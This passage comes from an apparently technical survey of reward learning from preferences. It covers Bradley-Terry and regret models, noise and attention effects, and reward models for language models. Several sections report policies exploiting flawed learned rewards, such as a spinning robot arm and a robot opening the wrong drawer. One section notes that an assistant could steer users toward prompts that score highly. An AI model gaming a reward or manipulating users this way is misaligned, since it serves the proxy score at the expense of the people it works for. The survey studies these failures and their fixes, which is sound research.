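where G is the return under a candidate reward and ε_r is a tolerance for conflicting answers. Each return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, so every comparison adds one linear constraint. Demonstrations add further linear constraints, and the learner can combine the two.

The method can be used without knowing how reward gaps determine answer probabilities. But it extracts less information from noisy answers, because it doesn't use their frequencies to estimate the sizes of the gaps. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies all the constraints, so the learner needs a rule for picking a more useful reward. Kim and colleagues suggest maximising the difference in return between expert behaviour and poor behaviour, such as acting at random.

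In simulations with 10 states and two actions, the method's errors fell faster than those of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method as the number of comparisons grew. But the test favoured the linear constraints, because the simulated person followed a greedy choice rule while the pessimistic method assumed Bradley-Terry answers.

Kim and colleagues give a guarantee for new comparisons drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new answer violates its constraint is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of old comparisons. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4%. It makes sense for a reward function chosen before the answers arrive, but it can't hold for every reward function in the set. For example, with a million options and 1,000 comparisons, a reward function can fit every answer and still rank nearly all the other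 options backwards.

Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns predictions of similar comparisons. A learned reward can predict these accurately and still produce a poor policy. The guarantee doesn't cover a changed environment, and Kim and colleagues leave transfer to similar environments for future work.

The linear constraints are still useful after the environment changes. Given the new transition rule, the difference in return between any two policies is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so linear programming can find its largest and smallest values over all rewards that satisfy the constraints. In the heat wave, the learner could check whether venting a hot greenhouse beats heating it under every such reward. If it doesn't, the learner can ask the grower about that choice next.

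## Experiments in which accurate predictions of preferences gave bad policies

A learned reward can also produce bad policies in the environment where the learner collected its data, even if it predicts new preferences well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of such failures. Its reward networks predicted held-out comparisons of robot behaviour with 93% to 98% accuracy. But on two of the three main tasks, policies trained on the learned rewards failed at least 90% of the time.

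### Three robot tasks

In Reacher, the first task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. All three are simulations with a built-in reward function, which Tien and colleagues treated as the true reward and hid from the learner.

The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, and they labelled all 52,326 pairs by which trajectory had the higher true return. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test comparisons. They trained a reward network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. They then used an ordinary reinforcement learning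 algorithm to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | True return with learned reward | True return with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

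The learning algorithm did not cause these failures. In Reacher, for example, the learned reward gave the failing policy a return of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so the algorithm had succeeded in finding a policy that scored highly under the learned reward.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In Feeding, the network had learned to reward the signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face, where it stayed in nearly all the training trajectories. The policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and then past it.

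More comparisons of the same kind didn't reliably help. In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was an exception, and its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when there were at least 7,140 comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward, which depends mostly on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

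### Why the test comparisons missed the errors

The test and training trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions. In Reacher's training data, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. At ordinary speeds, this weight rarely changes which of two trajectories has the higher return. But a policy that spins much faster than anything in the data can get a large learned reward, and no test comparison includes that behaviour.

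One hour in a hot greenhouse is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the data contain these actions:

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Idle | 49.9% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Heat | 0.1% | 0 | 4 |

If we draw pairs of different actions from these data, only 0.4% include heating. The learned reward gets all of those wrong but still predicts 99.6% of error-free answers. Its average error is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. Yet the controller heats every time and loses 3.5, the most it could lose. Making heating rarer in the data would bring the average error as close to zero as we like without reducing this loss.

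Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a low expected error on the data doesn't guarantee a low loss for the policy. A guarantee needs a further condition on coverage. Let e be the average absolute error on the data, and let C(π) be the largest ratio between how often a policy π takes an action and how often that action occurs in the data. The error in the estimated return of π is then at most C(π)·e. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward,

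loss ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] · e.

Over several hours, C also accounts for the state and the hour, and e is the sum of the hourly average errors. In the example, C(π*) is 1/0.5 = 2 and C(π̂) is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the bound is about 4.0, not far above the actual loss of 3.5. If the three actions appeared equally often in the data, both values of C would be 3, and with the same average error the loss would be at most 0.024.

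*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of coverage argument to turn a bound on the average squared error into a bound on the loss, for one-step decisions with numerical reward labels. In practice, C(π̂) is the difficult term, because nobody knows which policy the learned reward will favour until they have optimised that reward. A pessimistic learner avoids this term and needs coverage only of the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a proof that, when rewards are observed, such coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset.

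If no reward is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2Hε, and this bound doesn't depend on a coverage ratio. But a test on randomly chosen comparisons can't show that every error is below ε, because it would have to sample the rare actions too.

### What made the failures worse

Tien and colleagues also varied the learner's inputs, its network and the quality of the answers.

Irrelevant inputs made the policy much worse in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, and the policy improved almost steadily as the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

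Noisy answers and larger networks had a less visible effect. The table gives EPIC distances between the learned and true rewards, first on the kind of behaviour in the training data and then on the behaviour that occurred during policy optimisation. (The two pairs of rows come from different experiments.)

| Learned reward | Distance on training behaviour | Distance during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
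| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Error-free answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both experiments, the reward that looked better on the training behaviour led to a worse policy. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5%.

Noise did harm, even though Bradley-Terry noise lets a learner measure the sizes of rewards in a small table by asking about near-ties many times. Here each pair of trajectories had only one label, and fewer than 3% of the noisy labels disagreed with the true order, so the labels probably revealed little about reward sizes.

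Withholding information from the reward network did even more damage. In one set of Feeding runs, the success rate was 97% when the network received all the relevant information. It fell to 4% when the network received no information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information was needed only to learn the reward. The error in the learned reward did show up on the training behaviour, where the EPIC distance rose from 0.165 to 0.684.

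In Itch Scratching, more data, a larger network and perfect preference labels all failed to produce a working policy. Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force at the same time, and the network didn't learn this combination from the separate measurements. Performance improved greatly when the network received an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

### Newer experiments

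The 2022 networks were small, and all the behaviour and labels were simulated. Researchers have since found similar failures with large pretrained reward models and on a physical robot, along with some fixes that work.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained rewards for handling the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, so the comparisons couldn't show whether size or colour mattered. A Bradley-Terry reward model correctly predicted 98% of new comparisons with the same colours, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. When the model used camera images, the swap lowered its accuracy from 83% to 17%, far below chance, which suggests that it relied mostly on colour.

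The proposed fix adds a reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". The method splits the learned reward into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the answer and keeps the remainder equal for both trajectories. When training included a second task in which the larger cube was blue, the method reached 82% accuracy on the swapped picking task, compared with 60% for training on both tasks without reasons. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. The reasons were computer-generated, and a person might give vaguer or less reliable ones.

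In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied visual reward models, which score a robot's behaviour from camera images and an instruction. One of their tests used a physical robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained its policy in simulation with Robometer, one such reward model. For comparison, they trained policies on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

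| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training raised the success rate, but it also nearly tripled the rate at which the real robot opened the wrong drawer, a problem that the success rate alone would not have revealed.

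The usual accuracy check did not reveal this either. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and most of the others were easy to recognise because the robot had barely moved anything.

Unlike in the spinning arm experiment, the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts, so the test covered this error, but it did not show in the average. Staying close to the initial policy therefore does not prevent the error. When training penalises distance from the initial policy (measured by KL divergence), the ideal result multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the alternatives it can replace. Most attempts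 scored low, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common as low-scoring attempts became rarer.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only the initial policy's behaviour, and it predicted correctly in all nine studies where they applied it. In a stacking task, it flagged one of three arrangements of the objects. Training then raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two. Their fix edits the images used to score each attempt so that every object the instruction doesn't mention appears in its original place, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. The fix needs no human labels, but it requires knowing which objects the robot should move.

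Asking richer questions has also helped on real robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a method that learns several separate dimensions of reward succeeded in an average of 75% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 33% or 34% for learning from single overall preferences. These success rates don't measure how well either kind of reward predicted new answers.

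### Regularisation, repeated questions and reuse

Despite these results, a learner might get a good policy without accurate rewards everywhere, either by staying near its data or by asking for more preferences whenever the policy reaches new states or actions.

The hot greenhouse shows how regularisation can work. Let d(a) be the share of action a in the data and π(a) the probability that a policy takes it. The chi-squared divergence is

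χ² = Σ (π(a) − d(a))² / d(a).

The learned reward can overstate a policy's improvement over the data by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward error in the data. That standard deviation is 0.126 here. A controller that always heats has χ² = 999. If we limit χ² to 1, the best policy under the faulty table vents 99.6% of the time and heats 0.4%. This policy loses only 0.014, even though the table still contains the error of 4.

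*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In its experiments on faulty rewards, penalising differences in the states and actions that a policy visits gave better true returns than penalising differences in its action probabilities. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty on KL divergence, but it did not solve the problem at any strength they tested. They estimated the divergence with a second network, which they trained beforehand and then froze, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network's errors as well. Regularisation also discourages good behaviour that is rare in the data.

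Collecting new comparisons during training has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and their agents learned most of the tasks. Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds in a preliminary experiment. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old trajectories, and updated the reward and the policy. The test error became very low, but the policies remained poor.

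*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) got better results by starting from a reward function written by a person. Its method optimises a policy for that function, compares the policy's trajectories with those of a safe reference policy, and learns a correction. If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tries to lower the reward of the worse trajectory and leave the better one's unchanged, on the assumption that most harmful errors are rewards that are too high. In tests on a set of benchmarks with exploitable rewards, again with simulated answers, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

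*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that if the best policy depends on a feature that a fixed collection of behaviour doesn't cover, no choice of labels from that collection can reveal the feature's value, so new questions must concern new behaviour.

A reward learned through repeated rounds of preference questions may be useless for training a new policy, even if the original policy is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze rewards learned this way and used them to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse, probably because a better policy supplies mostly good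 trajectories for comparison, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour with which every new policy starts.

In a smaller test, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policy seldom visited the other room, and individual reward networks sometimes assigned it high rewards by accident. Some of the new policies did substantially better than the original, but almost as many did substantially worse. Averaging five networks reduced these accidental rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work on larger problems.

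## When people do not compare behaviour by its total reward

The guarantees for learning from comparisons assume that a person adds up the rewards in each trajectory and tends to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge by regret instead, which is how far the behaviour departs from the best the agent could have done.

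### Judging decisions by their regret

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that an agent can earn from state s onwards, and let Q*(s, a) be its expected return if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. If τ₁ and τ₂ are two segments of behaviour, the usual model and the regret model are

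return model: P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)), where G(τ) = Σ r(s, a)

regret model: P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)), where regret(τ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a).

In an environment without randomness, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes

regret(τ) = V*(first state) − [G(τ) + V*(last state)].

Unlike the return, the regret therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a return of −2, so the return model predicts a 50:50 split. The regret is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

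The two models can also predict opposite choices. In the sealed greenhouse, suppose the grower compares an hour of venting a mild greenhouse (reward 3.0) with an hour of heating a cold one (reward 2.5), and the day isn't over yet. Under the return model, the grower chooses venting with probability 0.62. But venting makes a mild greenhouse cold and leaves the grower 2.5 worse off than idling would, while heating is the best action in a cold greenhouse. Under the regret model, the grower therefore chooses heating with probability 0.92.

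In the regret model, luck does not affect preferences when outcomes are random. Buying a lottery ticket has a high return if the ticket wins, but it is still a poor decision.

The two models give identical probabilities if the environment has no randomness and both segments run from the same first state to the end of the episode. Their probabilities differ for short clips, such as those that Christiano and colleagues used.

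### What regret answers determine

Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited answers, covering all pairs of segments of some fixed length, determine which policies are optimal. This is a weaker goal than identifying the reward. They prove that the regret model is always identifiable in this sense, with or without noise in the answers (Theorem 3.1). A segment's regret cannot be negative, so the segments chosen at least half the time against any other segment are exactly those made up of optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, so the answers determine all the optimal policies.

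The return model fails this test in three situations. Error-free answers don't show whether a gamble is worth taking. Comparisons of equally long segments don't reveal a constant in the reward, which matters when episodes can end early. If every segment is a single step, discounting doesn't affect the comparison, so a learner that doesn't already know the discount factor can't infer it. Skalse and colleagues avoided all three problems in their strongest result by assuming Bradley-Terry noise, fragments of every length and a known discount factor.

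If the goal is an accurate reward, the ranking of the two models is reversed. Potential shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same amount, the potential of s, so it never changes an advantage. The learner therefore can't detect potential shaping from regret answers, whichever segments the person compares. The five-hour greenhouse has 45 rewards and 15 combinations of state and hour. Each combination has its own free potential, so under the regret model the learner can find only 30 independent numbers. Under the return model it can find 40 from arbitrary sequences and 44 from one-hour fragments. Showing impossible sequences doesn't help under the regret model, because the grower judges each action by what it would normally lead to. Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove some of the freedom in the potentials, and asking about a second environment with different transition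 rules should too.

### How well each model describes people

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards described as sums of money. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these rewards by playing practice rounds, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

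They fitted a single scaling factor for each model and measured how well the model predicted held-out answers. The average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well. Pairs with the same difference in return gave more direct evidence, because people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

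With at least a tenth of the answers, about 180, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With between 18 and 91 answers, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the return model. Without them, it did worse than acting at random.

The study covers one small task without randomness, and participants were told the rewards. It shows that people who know the rewards don't simply add them up, but it is weaker evidence about people whose wishes nobody has written down, which is the situation reward learning is for. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, and the researchers deliberately made that hard in most of the grid.

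### Mistaking the advantage for the reward

Most learning algorithms assume the return model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out what such an algorithm learns if people actually compare behaviour by regret.

Both models have the form

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(Σ g(s, a) over τ₁ − Σ g(s, a) over τ₂).

The learner looks for the function g that best explains the answers and calls it the reward. If the answers follow regret, the function that explains them is A*. For the first four hours in the sealed greenhouse, the learner would find this table:

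| State | Heat | Idle | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
| Mild | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Hot | −4.0 | −2.5 | 0 |

An agent that plans with this table still behaves optimally. The highest entry in every row is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects 0 only if it always takes an action with an entry of 0. These are the optimal actions under the true reward. The agent can find them without planning by picking the highest entry in each row, and the discount factor makes no difference.

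Yet the table differs from the grower's reward. It gives the same value to heating a cold greenhouse and idling in a mild one, although the true rewards are 2.5 and 4.0. After the learner removes the best constant, the largest error is 1.5. More data from the same grower won't reduce this error, and testing the policy in this greenhouse won't detect it.

A change in the environment can expose the difference between the true rewards and the table of advantages. Suppose the heater is broken and the air outside is warm, so a cold greenhouse becomes mild only if the controller opens the roof. The greenhouse starts the day cold. With the true rewards, the controller would vent once and then idle, for a return of 0.5 + 4 × 4 = 16.5. In the table, venting has a value of −3.5 and heating has a value of 0, so a controller that uses the table as its rewards heats all day, for a true return of only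 12.5. Heating has the highest value in the table for a cold greenhouse only because it used to make the greenhouse mild.

The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. Ng and colleagues recommended this potential in 1999 because it makes learning easier. In experiments on 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm did need less experience to find a good policy with the estimated advantage than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why methods based on the return model work well in practice even though the model describes people poorly.

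Estimation errors can spoil the result when episodes may end early. The argument depends on the maximum being exactly 0 in every state, and the undetermined constant can shift it. If some loop then has a positive total, the agent may go round it forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even when it should carry on. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, planning with the estimate gave a different return from taking the action with the highest estimate. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode to the compared segments moved the maxima closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

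### A person who is noisier than assumed

Even if people do compare total rewards, the learner needs a correct model of how the chance of a mistake depends on the reward gap. Suppose the grower is twice as noisy as the learner assumes and prefers the better option with probability σ(gap/2). Idling in a mild greenhouse is worth 1 more than venting it, so the grower chooses idling with probability 0.62 instead of 0.73. The learner converts 0.62 into a gap of 0.5. It halves every other gap too, so the rewards in its table span 2 instead of 4. Once it has removed the best constant, the largest error is 1. A guarantee that the error is at most 0.2 with 95% probability will almost certainly fail, however many answers the learner collects.

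Halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the controller behaves as before. The scale matters when the learned reward is combined with a quantity that has its own scale. Suppose that opening the roof now carries a penalty of 1.5 for wear on the motor. In the last hour of the day, venting a hot greenhouse has a true reward 2 higher than idling, so it is still the better choice. In the halved table the difference is only 1, so the controller idles.

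Other mistakes about the noise distort some gaps more than others. In the greenhouse, the gap between the best and worst pairs is 4. The learner can estimate it by comparing the two pairs directly or by adding up the gaps in a chain of eight near-ties, each 0.5. The next table shows what the learner would infer from each method with unlimited answers.

| How the grower really answers | Chain of near-ties | Direct comparison |
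|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Twice as noisy on every question | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Twice as noisy on near-ties only | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| At random 10% of the time | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| With normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1) | 6.5 | 10.4 |

When two options are nearly tied, the learner infers the size of the gap almost entirely from small departures from 50% in how often people choose each one. If people find fine distinctions harder than the model assumes, the learner underestimates every gap in the chain, and the errors add up. When the gap is wide, the learner infers its size from rare mistakes, which a few careless answers can outweigh. Which questions are safer therefore depends on which mistakes people make, and the index that Drago and colleagues use to choose a chain doesn't account for this.

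In three of the five rows, the chain and the direct comparison disagree. A learner that uses both kinds of question can detect that something is wrong, but one that uses only a chain can't, because some set of rewards always fits a chain perfectly.

### When attention varies between questions

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, turns this kind of disagreement into a general test. The model assumes that people have limited attention and overlook differences that are hard to see. For a comparison with a true reward gap Δ, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first option is

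ℓ = η + βΔ,

where β measures how much attention the question gets and η is a habit unrelated to the reward, such as a liking for a familiar format. An even split of answers can then mean that two options are equally good (Δ = 0), or that people didn't notice a large difference between them (β near 0).

If β is the same for every question and η is zero, the learned reward is the true one multiplied by β, as with the noisy grower. If β varies, the answers may not fit any reward function. They fit one exactly when the values of ℓ sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

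A learner that fits Bradley-Terry rewards anyway can get the ranking wrong. Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.525 each, and B to C with probability 0.622, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the learner ranks B first. B's wide margin over C raises its fitted reward more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

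Xing proves that for any reward table, some combination of attention and habits reproduces the answers exactly, so more data or a more flexible reward model won't help. Without habits, every table that agrees with the majority on each compared pair fits equally well. Unknown attention therefore removes the advantage of noisy answers over error-free ones, and the learner can recover only the order of the options it has compared.

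Low attention also makes each answer less informative. The number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows like 1/(β²Δ²), so a question that gets a tenth of the attention needs about a hundred times as many answers.

Xing looked for inconsistent loops in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. Loops that no set of scores could explain accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many people and many prompts. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result.

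A second dataset shows more directly how much β can differ. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gaps. The slope relating gaps to log-odds varied by a factor of six between people, so a grower twice as noisy as expected would be unremarkable. People also took longer when the gap was smaller, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of a gap, which a single answer barely did. Recording them could help a learner tell a true tie from an overlooked difference, although this evidence comes from a visual task, not judgements of value.

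### Noise that depends on the option

Noise can also belong to the options themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* recovers an option's mean reward r and noise level s from two anchor questions: whether the option reaches a low threshold t₁, and whether it reaches a higher threshold t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds each threshold, then

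s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 ("acceptable") and 3 ("good"), and the grower rates an hour of heating a cold greenhouse at least acceptable 93% of the time and good 31% of the time. For a normal distribution, these shares correspond to z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the noise level s is 1 and the reward r is 2.5. If the shares were 77% and 40%, the reward would still be 2.5 but the noise level would be 2.

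With unlimited answers, these anchor questions identify every reward completely, including the additive constant. This assumes that "acceptable" and "good" each keep the same meaning across all options. The paper's guarantee for finite data limits only the average squared error, so rare options can still have large errors.

The anchor labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. In one comparison, these labels raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 79.4% for a Bradley-Terry model to between 79.9% and 83.8%. Some of that gain may come from the judges' extra knowledge rather than from solving the identification problem.

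### Several objectives and hidden states

A person may also have no single reward. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two trajectories are equally good or that they are incomparable. In their model, each trajectory has a separate utility for each objective, such as plant growth and energy saved. A clear preference depends on the sum of the differences in utility, and "incomparable" becomes more likely the more those differences conflict.

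If the comparisons are varied enough and utilities are weighted sums of known features, the answers determine the summed utility of every trajectory up to the usual constant, but they determine much less about the separate objectives. With two objectives, the learner can find the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale, and it can't tell which objective is which. If one day is better than another by 3 for growth and worse by 1 for energy, the answers would be the same if it were better by 3 for energy and worse by 1 for growth. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the conflicting part fit the answers equally well.

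This ambiguity does not affect a policy that maximises the sum. With two objectives, the policies that the learner finds by varying the objectives' weights are also efficient, meaning that no other policy is better for both objectives. With three objectives, some of these policies may be only approximately efficient.

The model also implies that a learner loses little by discarding the undecided answers, as many practical systems do. Among the remaining answers, the probability of preferring the first trajectory is exactly σ(difference in summed utility), which is the Bradley-Terry model. This property depends on the formula that Drago and colleagues chose, and it does not show what people do when they have to choose one of the trajectories.

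*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry model but drops the assumption that the learner can see the state. If the greenhouse has an unreliable thermometer, the learner has to work out the probability of each state from past readings and actions. If those probabilities are 0.8 for mild and 0.2 for hot, the expected reward for idling is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.5. To compute the probabilities, the learner needs a model of the weather and the thermometer, which it also has to estimate.

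Their bound on the error in the reward has three parts. One shrinks as people answer more comparisons, one comes from the faulty model of the environment, and one comes from the penalty that keeps the estimate stable. If the model of the environment stays fixed, more comparisons don't remove the part that comes from its faults.

The bound requires errors in the beliefs to fade over time. This is guaranteed under the strict condition (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1, where κ₁ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from two different states under the same action, and κ₂ is the smallest overlap between the sensor readings in two different states. In the greenhouse with random weather, κ₁ is 0.3, so κ₂ must be above 0.86. The thermometer would have to give almost the same readings in a cold greenhouse as in a hot one. An accurate thermometer makes the state easy to infer but violates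 the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee in one of the easiest cases.

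## Reward models for language models

Most preference data today go into training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write replies with high scores. The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal representation of a prompt and reply into a single number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model. The prompt x is the state, the reply y is the action, and an episode lasts one step, so the return is the score r(x, y).

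### One free constant for each prompt

People rarely compare replies to different prompts, so the comparison graph falls into at least one separate piece per prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own free constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For example, the two sets of scores in this table predict exactly the same answers:

| Prompt | Reply | Score | Alternative score |
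|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I water tomatoes? | A | 3 | 3 |
| | B | 1 | 1 |
| Which wild mushrooms are safe to eat? | C | 6 | 1 |
| | D | 4 | −1 |

The constants don't affect which reply to a given prompt is best. They don't change the best policy in ordinary RLHF either. Training draws the prompts from a fixed distribution, so the constants add the same amount to every policy's expected score.

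However, an assistant that sends any reply scoring above 2 would send A, C and D under the first set of scores but only A under the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score cannot be interpreted as a probability, so uses such as safety filters need a separate calibration step.

Comparing scores across prompts is just as unreliable. The assistant appears to handle mushrooms better than tomatoes under the first set of scores, and worse under the second. Two assistants' average scores can be compared only if both answer the same prompts, so that the constants cancel. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring replies in a large collection may mostly be selecting prompts with high constants.

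In a long conversation, a reply can influence what the user asks next. If training adds up the scores of all the replies, the assistant can get a higher total score by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

A trained reward model's score includes a constant for each prompt, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't determine. The constant cancels in every such comparison, so its value comes from the network's initial weights and from side effects of learning about replies. Finding the constants requires other data, such as comparisons between prompts or the judgements against fixed thresholds in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

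### Why the guarantees for tables do not carry over

The methods for tables require every option to appear in at least one comparison, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens to a single prompt. Many prompts in preference datasets have only two replies and one judgment of which is better. A learner that treated each reply separately would learn nothing about a third reply from that judgment.

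A reward model can score the third reply only because it uses the same weights for every text. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues apply wherever the comparisons cover those features. But a network learns its own features, and the bound of Chen and colleagues for networks is useless when there are more parameters than comparisons. Accuracy on replies outside the data therefore depends on whether the network represents replies of similar quality in similar ways. Developers have to test whether it does.

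### What a fitted score converges to

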